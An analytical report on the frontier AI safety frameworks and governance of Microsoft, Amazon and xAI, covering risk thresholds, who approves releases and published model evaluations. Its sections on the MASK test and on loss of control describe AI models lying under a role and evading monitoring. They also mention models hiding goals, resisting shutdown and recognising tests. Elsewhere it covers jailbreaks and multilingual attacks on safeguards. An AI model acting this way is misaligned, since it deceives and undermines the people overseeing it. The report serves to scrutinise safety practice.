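Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list in 2026 but has not set levels for either. It is still researching how to test for them before deployment and how much risk to accept. Until it finishes, assessors can look for these abilities but have no scale for scoring them. The EU Code will require Microsoft to set measurable levels for any model the Code's safety chapter covers.

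### Rating a model's autonomy

The high level for advanced autonomy leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Suppose that Heron completes 60% of a set of office and research tasks that would take a person three days, and usually recovers from its own mistakes. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it reaches the high level. One might think 60% is enough, because a user can run a failed task again. The other might point out that Heron failed nearly every task that involved negotiating with people, and doubt that the rest amount to a "range of generalist tasks". A version that could reliably do one day's work would also be hard to classify, because medium stops at a few hours and high starts at multiple days.

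The other way for a model to get a high rating is to complete "the vast majority of coding tasks" as well as an expert. Microsoft doesn't specify which tests count or what share of tasks makes a vast majority, and the choice of test matters. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model from the company's Microsoft AI division, gives the model's scores as 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which sets longer software engineering tasks. The model might seem close to a high rating on the first test, but not on the second.

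Microsoft can release a model rated medium to customers under its ordinary responsible AI rules, but a model rated high needs further review and stronger safeguards first.

### Safeguards and the three-part case

For a high-risk model, Microsoft requires security that would stop most criminal groups and insiders from stealing it. These measures include encrypting the model's weights, restricting who can access them and hiring outsiders to simulate a theft. A critical model needs the strictest protection, such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Microsoft admits that security practices are not yet good enough for that level.

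Staff also add safeguards against misuse, including trained refusals, monitoring and a phased release to trusted users, and then assess the model again. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the model's risk to low or medium.

This second assessment makes sense for weapons, because a model that reliably refuses to help is less dangerous to release. It is harder to apply to autonomy. A model reaches the high level by doing several days' work unaided, which many customers want. Filters and monitoring could make such a model safer, but they would not reduce its ability to a few hours' work. The framework doesn't specify whether good monitoring is enough to lower the rating. If it isn't, the framework would stop Microsoft from releasing a very good coding agent.

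The assessments then go to the executives with a recommendation for deployment, which must establish three things:

1. Safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk.
2. The model's marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk.
3. The safeguards and documentation will allow Microsoft to deploy the model in a secure and trustworthy way.

The first point depends on test results. The second is a value judgement, and Microsoft gives no method for making it, so the same discussion could include a product team's sales forecast and a biologist's estimate of misuse. The third is more practical. For example, a model might pass its tests but have documentation that doesn't warn customers about a weakness they need to guard against.

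A model must meet all three conditions to be recommended. A model with high residual risk therefore fails regardless of its benefits, and a medium-risk model that offers nothing new should in principle fail too. Microsoft's rule is clearer here than Meta's.

The executives can accept or reject the recommendation. They must also judge whether staff made "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model" when preparing it. This gives them grounds to ask how hard the testers tried, which matters because a low score could mean either a safe model or a weak test. But they mostly rely on a written file, and Microsoft doesn't require them to meet the testers or see dissenting views.

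### Named and unnamed roles

The framework is precise about the later steps and silent about who carries out most of the earlier ones.

| Task | Who does it, according to the framework |
|---|---|
| Run the screening and the deeper assessment | Not named |
| Decide whether to involve outside testers | "Internal experts" independent of the model's developers |
| Set the risk level | Not named |
| Write the recommendation | Not named |
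| Approve deployment | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Review changes to practices under the framework | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Check compliance | Internal audit |
| Oversee the whole system | Board of directors |

Microsoft does not identify the Executive Officers. The most likely candidates are Brad Smith, its president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. They lead the Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so if he is one of the approvers, approval is not fully separate from AI development.

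The framework mentions delegates only briefly, but they matter because executives at a company of Microsoft's size delegate much of their work. It sets no minimum rank for a delegate and does not exclude someone from the division that built the model. A delegate from the product side might lack the authority and the degree of distance from the launch that Smith would bring if he decided personally.

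The unnamed internal experts have the narrower job of deciding whether to bring in outside testers, who might notice something that Microsoft's staff had missed. The framework requires these experts to be independent of the model's developers, but does not require this of the people who run the tests or assign the score.

Under the framework, Chief Responsible AI Officer Natasha Crampton reviews changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them, and the company must publish material revisions within 30 days. She has no stated power to veto changes or role in approving individual models, though she may well take part in those approvals as a delegate or adviser.

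Internal audit is independent, but Microsoft sets no schedule for it to examine the framework and does not specify whether auditors look at individual risk ratings. According to Microsoft's transparency report, its responsible AI leaders regularly brief the board through the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, but the framework does not require them to tell the committee when a model reaches a high or critical risk rating. Employees can report concerns anonymously through the company's existing channels, so they don't have to take complaints to the executives who approve models.

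Microsoft's 2026 revision weakened the published commitments in its framework. The 2025 version required a new deeper assessment at least every six months, while the current version requires one only after a material change in a deployed model's risks. Microsoft also reduced its scheduled discussions of the framework from every six months to once a year. In its transparency report, Microsoft describes the changes as clarifications that "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". There is reason to be careful with that description, although Microsoft's staff may already have worked this way.

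### The offices behind the framework

Three parts of Microsoft do most of the publicly visible work. The Office of Responsible AI handles policy and sensitive cases, the AI Red Team attacks models and products to find faults, and the Microsoft AI division builds the company's own general-purpose models.

The Office defines the uses of AI that Microsoft restricts. Teams must also notify it of "sensitive uses", including those that could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to the OECD. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

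One sensitive case was Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. The reviewers worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without knowing enough about the user. These are serious concerns, but judging them takes different skills from judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The figures show that Microsoft has a large system for approving products, but they give little indication of how many people can assess catastrophic risks. The Office also started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to advise on new abilities, such as memory and controlling a computer, before formal policy covers them.

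The framework does not name its testers, but the AI Red Team, founded in 2018, is the most likely candidate. The team works independently of product teams and tests the models and products that Microsoft classes as high risk, so whoever classifies a model also decides whether it gets independent testers. Microsoft says that developers generally test the rest themselves and that others review their work before launch.

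The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than the year before. These covered products as well as models, so the total does not measure how much time the team spent on frontier risks. Microsoft also worked with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and with ten firms that do more general testing. It appears to rely on outsiders for at least some of the specialist knowledge the framework needs.

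### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI and the red team worked together on the division's reasoning model. The division did its own red-teaming during development and used the results to train the model. By its count, attacks in its priority categories succeeded about 22% less often in the final version, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded about 44% less often.

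The AI Red Team and outside vendors then ran separate tests. According to Microsoft AI, they found that the model was vulnerable to automated attacks that keep refining a prompt until it works, and that it answered harmful requests in languages such as Yoruba, Burmese and Khmer that it reliably refused in English. The division turned these findings into new training data, which greatly reduced the first problem and considerably reduced the second.

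But these tests mostly measured whether the safeguards held. Structured tests of dangerous capabilities, including uplift studies, were "out of scope for this release". In 2023 Microsoft had said it was preparing independent red-teaming, on topics including biosecurity and cybersecurity, for new and highly capable models it might train.

MAI-Thinking-1 may have been too small to trigger the framework. It uses about 35 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, before reinforcement learning. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives a total of about 7 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which would add to the total. The 2025 version of the framework might not have covered the model either, because Microsoft AI compares it with models of similar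 size and does not present it as an advance beyond the frontier.

The launch documents do not resolve the question. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety results and gives no risk level. Several other entries, including the acceptable use policy, read "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft first offered the model to selected customers, then opened a public preview in August 2026 after what it calls "broader testing". That testing may have included some of the missing work. Microsoft's summary of the main risks lists harmful content, cyber misuse and the dangers of AI agents, but does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

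### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

The red team did much more on a smaller model that Microsoft built to find and repair security flaws. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a four-part assessment:

1. The team tested the model on tasks such as writing malware and finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, in an environment cut off from the internet.
2. An automated system attacked the safeguards, drawing on more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations.
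3. Security experts tried to bring out the model's full abilities and put it into realistic workflows to see whether several harmless-looking outputs could add up to an attack.
4. An independent third party did its own assessment and found no critical-severity problems.

This is close to the deeper assessment in the framework and is good evidence that Microsoft can test cyber capabilities thoroughly when it chooses to. The team was not fully independent, since it had also worked with the developers on how cautious the model should be. Microsoft gave access only to approved customers of MDASH, the security system it made the model for.

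The published scores are harder to interpret. The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks. But Microsoft tested the release version, which already had safety training, so some of the failures could be refusals. Microsoft also used a simple set of tools that might not have brought out everything the model could do. It also tested the model inside MDASH, a system that combines several models. Replacing 80% of the system's existing models with this one raised the system's score on CyberGym, a test of analysing real software vulnerabilities, from 88.4% to 95.95%. The card gives no risk level, so readers cannot tell how Microsoft weighed the zeros against the system's much stronger performance.

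## Amazon's evaluation team and its reporting line

At Amazon, the team that tests a frontier model must report a dangerous result to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers. This rule applies only when the testers conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. In the two evaluations that Amazon is known to have published under its framework, they concluded that the model had not crossed one. Microsoft's framework has no comparable reporting rule.

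Amazon set out the rule in its February 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework. Three of the document's eight pages describe the company's general security practices, and less than one page covers governance.

### The three thresholds

The framework has one capability threshold for each of three dangers:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
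- For cyberattacks, it must enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- For automated AI research, it must be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks.

For the first two, the model's help must go materially beyond publicly available research and tools. Amazon gives internet search as an example of such a tool but, unlike Meta, does not say whether another company's chatbot counts.

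These thresholds are high. A model that took a novice most of the way to a weapon would fall below the first, and one that automated 90% of AI research would fall below the third. Meta and Microsoft have intermediate levels for such models, but Amazon does not. Amazon also gives no numerical pass marks and has no threshold for loss of control.

### Testing ability, then safeguards

Testing begins with a "maximal capability evaluation", which is meant to find the limits of what the model can do. Amazon uses automated benchmarks, red-teaming by its own experts and outside specialists, and uplift studies. It expects that a single test will seldom be enough to show whether a model has reached a threshold.

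If the model has reached a dangerous capability threshold, Amazon adds two kinds of protection. Safety measures, such as trained refusals and filters, make it harder for users to draw out the dangerous ability. Security measures guard against anyone stealing the model's weights or disabling the filters. Testers then run a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether, for example, a malicious user can still reliably get dangerous help. If the safeguards fail, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has found better ones.

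Amazon tests models during training, before deployment and before any major update that could meaningfully improve a deployed model's abilities. But it does not define a frontier model, by computing power or otherwise, and it does not assign anyone to decide which models and updates qualify.

The promises also apply only to public release. Amazon does not promise to stop developing a model that crosses a threshold, or to limit its own employees' use of it. That is a serious gap for automated AI research, because a company would probably use such a model internally first. The Seoul commitments, which Amazon endorsed, include a promise not to develop a model at all in the extreme case.

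### Who hears about a crossed threshold

After the evaluating team reports a crossed threshold, Amazon's "senior leadership" reviews and approves the planned safeguards. It also reads the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision" on release. Amazon does not define senior leadership, so the three recipients of the report might make the decision themselves or pass it to someone above them. The framework has no procedure for resolving disagreements and gives no role to the board of directors or internal audit.

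As is usual for a risk owner, the senior vice president can order a fix but also has a model to launch. The report also goes to the Chief Security Officer, so at least one executive outside the development organisation knows the result. That officer's department can judge a hacking test well, but is probably less able to judge whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen.

The senior vice president may also influence the evaluations before receiving the results. The evaluators' affiliation, Amazon Nova Responsible AI, includes the name of the model family they test, which suggests that they work in or close to the organisation that builds it. If so, the senior vice president may also control their budget, deadlines and promotions. Amazon's framework doesn't protect them from pressure to reach a convenient answer. It also doesn't promise them adequate resources, whereas Meta's framework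 promises these to its Director of Alignment and Risk.

When the team finds that no threshold was crossed, Amazon says only that the results "will be reviewed during launch processes", without identifying the reviewers. The Chief Security Officer may see the results anyway, but the framework does not require it.

Heron's two specialists disagree about whether it gives a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. If the team sides with the specialist who thinks it does, three senior people receive a report and Amazon's leaders must approve the safeguards. If it sides with the other, the result goes into the ordinary launch review, and the executives may never learn that the specialists disagreed. The executives would most need to know about close calls, but the framework lets the evaluating team decide whether they hear about them.

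### Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) was the first evaluation published under the framework. Nova Premier was then Amazon's most capable model that could process text, images and video. The second evaluation was *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026). The table combines the main benchmark scores from both evaluations and includes the older Nova Pro for comparison.

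| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, hazardous knowledge of biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem, hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA, finding the error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench, the same kind of task without multiple choice | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, troubleshooting virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
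| Cybench hacking challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench hacking challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Nova Premier showed only slightly more knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry than Nova Pro, but it was much better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Such practical help could matter more to a novice than textbook facts.

Amazon then brought in Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, to examine biological risk. Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts graded each answer blind, perhaps without seeing one another's scores or knowing the answer's source.

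The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 prompts directly, including 44 that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond", or 61% of that category. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

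The framework has no level for this kind of near miss. The finding did not oblige the team to alert the three executives, even though the model had answered most of the questions it should have refused. Krishna and colleagues call the study exploratory and promise more rigorous ones. It also did not meet Amazon's definition of an uplift study, because nobody compared people who had the model with people who did not.

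The cybersecurity tests have a different weakness, which is that they were run with the model's safeguards on. Nova Premier did no better than Nova Pro on the 40 Cybench challenges, which the evaluators took as a sign that its greater knowledge had not made it better at real attacks. But in one challenge, the model worked out how to exploit a flaw in a Python program, and content filters blocked it before it could write the attack. The evaluators suggest that some other failures reflected safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the scores understate the model's maximum ability.

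Amazon's own cybersecurity teams did the human testing in this area. They tried to get the model to write malware that would escape detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that the model met the safety requirements, largely because it deflected requests or triggered filters. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but Amazon names no outside reviewer for cybersecurity and does not say how many testers took part or how long they spent.

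The case is stronger for automated AI research. The evaluators used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a deliberately damaged language model. It inferred much of the model's structure from error messages, but the version it submitted crashed. METR examined full transcripts from six tasks and found that every solution either failed or was materially worse than the reference solution. METR found no sign that refusals had made Nova Premier look less capable than it was.

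Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed. Automated judges flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, up from 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon concluded that none of it crossed a threshold, and METR found no precursors of sabotage or strategic deception in the logs. But METR noticed that filters had been active during these trials and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off.

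The evaluators concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release and reported that the external reviewers agreed. The specific findings they attribute to those reviewers cover only biological threats, examined by Nemesys, and automated research, examined by METR.

### Nova 2.0 Lite

For the second evaluation, Nemesys ran a much larger study of weapons risk, with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the overall threshold, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics.

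The response counts in Amazon's favour, because the company acted on a problem found by outside testers and published the finding. But Krishna and colleagues summarise the study in a single paragraph. They do not describe the participants' tasks, the size of the uplift or how many people worked without the model. They also do not report a follow-up test of whether the stronger filters removed the uplift.

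It is also hard to tell how close the model came to the threshold. A defender of the rating could point out that a novice with a better plan would still need radioactive material, and so could not reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A critic could reply that the threshold covers four kinds of weapon, including radiological ones, and that reassuring results for the other three should not offset a bad result for this one. The evaluators do not explain how they or Nemesys weighed these points.

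Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, and Nova Premier scored 30%, a result that did not appear in Amazon's July report. These scores make a careful uplift study more important, although a model that answers difficult questions better than experts cannot necessarily guide a novice through the work.

In cybersecurity, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 Cybench challenges without guidance, while each of the earlier models had solved one. Amazon calls this a 7.5% improvement, but it is a rise of 7.5 percentage points, from 2.5% to 10%. Testers also connected the model to Hack The Box, a platform with realistic corporate networks to attack. They first let it work alone, then gave it extra context where it failed, and finally had people work alongside it. The only improvement they found was a marginal one in cloud security.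 The low scores make it plausible that the model was below the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark scored far higher on Cybench a few months later, though the two companies may have set up the test differently.

METR again reviewed the evidence on automated research, and this time Amazon printed its statement in full. METR believed that the model did not cross the threshold, based mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon had supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities and to put an upper limit on how long employees could have used the model before its public release. The information on employee use partly makes up for the fact that the framework doesn't address internal use. However, METR did not run the tests itself, and it had earlier given Amazon feedback on the framework whose threshold it was applying.

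The report is dated 27 January 2026, but Nova Act, a service for building AI agents, was generally available by 2 December 2025. Nova Act runs on a custom version of the model. The evaluators call their results "indicative" of that version, but testing it separately would give stronger evidence.

Neither report describes the launch decision. Both give the evaluators' conclusion, but not who reviewed it, whether the Chief Security Officer saw it or who approved the release.

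### The people who signed the reports

Amazon names its evaluators, which Microsoft does not do in its framework or model cards. The first report has seven authors and the second has eight, all listed under Amazon Nova Responsible AI. Satyapriya Krishna, Matteo Memelli, Abhinav Mohanty, Payal Motwani and Rahul Gupta appear on both. Ninareh Mehrabi and Vincent Ponzo appear only on the first, and Tong Wang, Claire O'Brien Rajkumar and Spyros Matsoukas only on the second. Matsoukas is thanked for feedback in the first report.

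Mostly the same people at Amazon carried out both evaluations within about six months, which is good evidence of a continuing team. The group is close to a preparedness unit, although the word "responsible" in its name may cover much more than catastrophic risk.

The author lists are a poor guide to the size of the group, partly because authors contribute unequal amounts of work. Amazon's cybersecurity teams did essential work on Nova Premier, but the report does not name their members. Nemesys and METR also did work that Amazon would otherwise have had to staff. A missing name does not mean that someone left the company, since Mehrabi and Ponzo may have been working on something else. The number of people administering the framework could be equivalent to fewer than eight full-time posts or several times that many.

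Amazon's October 2025 report to the OECD describes a second group, a central Responsible AI Governance team. It works with responsible AI teams across the company, which write requirements for the people who build AI systems and assess whether they comply. The framework is supposed to be part of the same company-wide programme. The central team could serve as a second line of defence, but Amazon does not explain whether it can question a finding that a model is below a threshold. Amazon gives no staff numbers for either group, and many of its answers to the OECD refer readers back to the framework.

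### After Nova

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, published shortly before then, still cites the original text, and Amazon does not appear to have published a new version since. It promised changes only "as necessary", so it may have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged.

The evaluators also promised safety reports on later Nova models as these became generally available. Amazon's technical report describes Nova 2 as a family of four models, but only Lite seems to have received a published evaluation under the framework. Because the promise depended on general availability, it may not have covered all the others. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that the company was retiring most of the family, including Premier, to concentrate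 on a single frontier model.

That model seems to be Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. The announcement comes from a group called Amazon Frontier Model Research, so it is unclear whether the Nova Responsible AI team still does the testing or works under another name. *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president, presented Ergo at Amazon's annual cloud conference. This makes him a plausible candidate for the executive who would be told of a crossed threshold, although the framework doesn't name that executive.

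Ergo will be a harder test of the framework than either Nova model. Amazon reports that it scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though it trails both on several other tests. A model this good at programming needs more thorough testing of its hacking skills than one that solved four Cybench challenges.

Amazon also released Ergo's weights for anyone to download. People who run the model on their own computers can avoid Amazon's filters and monitoring, which were the company's main response to the radiological finding, and can try to train away the model's refusals. Tests with the filters on would therefore reveal little about the risk of releasing Ergo. The evaluators would need to test it without filters, as METR recommended for Nova Premier, and do so before the go/no-go decision, because Amazon cannot recall downloaded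 copies.

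## xAI's framework and the people who ran it

xAI has published four versions of its framework, and none names the people responsible for the risks of Grok, its family of models. Two of the versions set firm numerical limits for releasing a model, but the company dropped both limits in June 2026. Most of what outsiders know about its safety staff comes from people who have left.

Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in February 2026. The combined business listed its shares in June and renamed the AI unit SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI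 to SpaceXSI* (2026). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) used the new name by 12 October, although the legal entity was still SpaceXAI LLC. All four versions of the framework carry the name xAI.

### A draft with placeholders

At the Seoul summit, xAI promised to publish a framework by February 2025, and that month it issued an eight-page draft. xAI expected the draft to apply only to future models "not currently in development" and planned to update it within three months.

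The draft had the most specific staffing plan of any version. xAI intended to appoint risk owners, for example one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A concern about Grok's knowledge of viruses would then have gone to a particular person. xAI did not say how senior the owners would be or whether they could delay a launch.

xAI's framework also listed tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, with a provisional limit for each. It wrote every limit as "X%" and added an example.

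| Test | Example limit | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% for average expert virologists |
| WMDP-Bio, hazardous knowledge of biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA, repairing laboratory procedures | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench, finding errors in procedures | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model in 2024, with ten attempts |
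| WMDP-Cyber, hazardous knowledge of hacking | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

xAI would have judged its safeguards adequate only if Grok stayed below these limits. A model able to answer correctly could presumably pass by refusing to answer. It would have had to refuse often, because GPT-4 had already exceeded two of the example limits.

To address loss of control, xAI suggested a limit on lying and four measures of a model's preferences, such as whether it valued coercive power and whether it would accept changes to its values. The company said its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed".

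The three months ran out in May 2025 without a new version. The next one carries the date 20 August.

### The limits of August 2025

The August document, called the Risk Management Framework, was no longer a draft for future models. In it, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deployment:

- The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
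- The model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure.

xAI's biology limit looks stricter than Meta's example of 80% refusals on BioTIER, though the questions may not be equally hard. The limit measures safeguards rather than ability, so a new Grok could become far better at helping someone design a pathogen without coming closer to it, as long as the model kept refusing restricted questions. Outsiders can't repeat the test because it is internal.

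xAI kept most of February's tests of dangerous knowledge and skill but gave none of them a limit. For cyberattacks, it relied on training Grok to refuse, because outside assessors had found its models less capable than a human professional. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the loss of thresholds as the biggest difference from the draft. That is slightly too strong, because two limits remained, but it is true of the tests of dangerous ability.

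xAI also made the limits less binding. In February it had said that safeguards were adequate only if Grok met the thresholds. In August it dropped that sentence and said it would "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment. Both versions allowed for a release whose benefits outweighed the risks shown by a particular benchmark, but the August version no longer had a firm rule on the other side.

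The passage on responsibility became vaguer too. xAI still described an "approach of designating risk owners" but no longer listed the three areas. In February it said it would "immediately" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, but in August it said only that it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted.

### What MASK can show about loss of control

In MASK, testers compare a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it has a reason to lie. Suppose Heron, the invented model, correctly answers that a medicine has a dangerous side effect. Testers then ask it to act as the manufacturer's press officer. If it tells a reporter that the medicine is harmless, that counts as a lie. Under xAI's limit, Heron could lie in 49 of 100 cases and still be fit for release.

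AI Lab Watch called it "crazy" to treat such a result as evidence of acceptable loss-of-control risk. The limit is lenient, but a stricter one would still leave untested whether a model can avoid monitoring, copy itself to another computer or resist being shut down, because MASK doesn't measure those abilities. In the example, Heron lied because someone gave it a role that called for lying, which could be a sign of too much obedience. A model with hidden goals might do well on MASK and still deceive its developers about those goals.

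xAI had some reason to choose the test. Staff can supervise an honest model more easily, and outsiders can run MASK themselves. Meta's published limit is looser still, at 40% honesty, but Meta combines it with other tests. xAI listed only one other example, a test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, and set no limit for it. The company also acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The MASK limit could therefore expose an unusually dishonest model, but a pass is very weak evidence that people would stay in control.

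### From California's law to the EU Code

xAI published its first Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) kept most of the August text and both limits. It adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where its own earlier definition had started at more than 100 deaths.

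In this version, xAI added two duties for risk owners, who were to watch for critical incidents and conduct periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation". The audits would merge the first and third lines of defence, because the person responsible for reducing a risk would also check whether the work had followed the rules. xAI didn't mention an independent auditor.

The December version of xAI's framework addressed internal use, which Amazon's leaves out. Before rolling a model out widely inside the company, xAI would review dangers such as the model evading oversight. Reviews before public deployment would cover benchmark results and safeguards. xAI did not say who would conduct either review or who could stop a release.

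The version of 30 June 2026 is a much larger rewrite, based on the EU Code's safety chapter, which xAI had signed. xAI (2026) promises to fully assess its frontier models at least once a year. It "may" run smaller evaluations after a model update, a serious incident, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, or a change in the grounds for accepting a risk. Heron's web browser could fall into the third group, but xAI does not assign anyone to decide whether it materially increases risk.

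Parts of the new text are stricter. xAI must judge a model's risks acceptable before developing, selling or using it any further, and must run evaluations before releasing it publicly. xAI dropped the passage about benefits outweighing a bad benchmark result. It also added harmful manipulation to its risk areas and included state-sponsored hackers among the attackers its security must address.

xAI doesn't define an acceptable risk. It refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins without specifying them, and gives no benchmarks or numerical limits. The omission is especially noticeable in cybersecurity. In December xAI still described its models as weaker than a human professional at hacking. In June it wrote that frontier models with the right tools could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", but it published no threshold for unacceptable uplift.

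| Version | Risk owners | Other governance | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Planned, with one per area as an example | Regular compliance reviews and anonymous reporting by employees, both planned | Placeholders only |
| August 2025 | Responsible for reducing risks, with no areas given | Similar review and reporting plans | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted answers, and fewer than 1 in 2 dishonest cases on MASK |
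| December 2025 | Also responsible for audits and watching for incidents | Reviews before deployment and before wide internal use | The same two |
| June 2026 | Mentioned only under incident reporting | Legal and compliance reviews | None |

The governance section of the June version is two sentences long. In it, xAI says that it has internal structures designed to meet the law and carry out the framework, including risk management throughout a model's life and continuing legal and compliance reviews. Lawyers and compliance staff could be more independent than risk owners who audit themselves, but the text doesn't indicate who they are, whether they see test results or what they can do about a bad one. xAI also removed its promise to protect employees who report breaches of the framework from retaliation, though the law may protect them anyway.

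xAI may have sent the AI Office a fuller version of its framework, because the EU Code lets companies publish only a summary of what they submit. If that version includes the missing numbers and names, only European officials can check them.

The framework does not appear to have changed since. In September 2026 the company linked to "SpaceXAI's" framework from a post on biosecurity, but it does not seem to have issued a new version under that name.

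### Norman Mu, Jimmy Ba and a small team

Norman Mu has said he led xAI's safety team through its first framework and model cards. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, was responsible for safety at a more senior level. Both left in early 2026. xAI may have appointed successors, but it has not identified them in its framework or on its public safety page.

The Washington Post reported that the safety team had only two or three people for much of 2025. If that is right, assigning a risk owner to each of the three areas in the draft would have taken up the whole team. The figure might not include everyone whose work affected safety, such as engineers who built filters or staff who moderated content.

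Between August and November 2025, xAI published a framework and several model cards, a considerable output for such a small team. The cards suggest that the team may have kept up by reusing tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reports results from the standard refusal test used for Grok 4 and concludes that the new model presented "a low risk" of malicious use and loss of control. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described the process as "largely similar" to the one for Grok 4. Reusing tests is sensible because it makes models comparable, and two or three people could do it. A team that small would struggle to recruit volunteers for an uplift study or spend weeks trying to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities.

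The testers gave Grok 4.1 the same instructions that customers' versions receive. According to xAI's framework, such instructions help enforce the company's refusal policy, so the tests may not have shown everything the model could do.

In February 2026 The Verge reported harsher claims from former employees, who described the safety organisation as defunct. They spoke anonymously and may have had grievances against the company. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI.

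His answer has some merit, because engineers who train a model can prevent problems that a separate department would find only later. But it fits badly with xAI's framework, which has risk owners "to foster accountability". If responsibility for biological risk is shared by everyone, no specific person has to refuse a launch when the filters fail.

The June 2026 framework, the first since Mu and Ba left, dropped the limits. Their departures may have contributed, but the move to the EU Code's format is an equally plausible explanation.

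### Devin Kim's allegations

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, days before SpaceX listed its shares. He alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about AI safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*).

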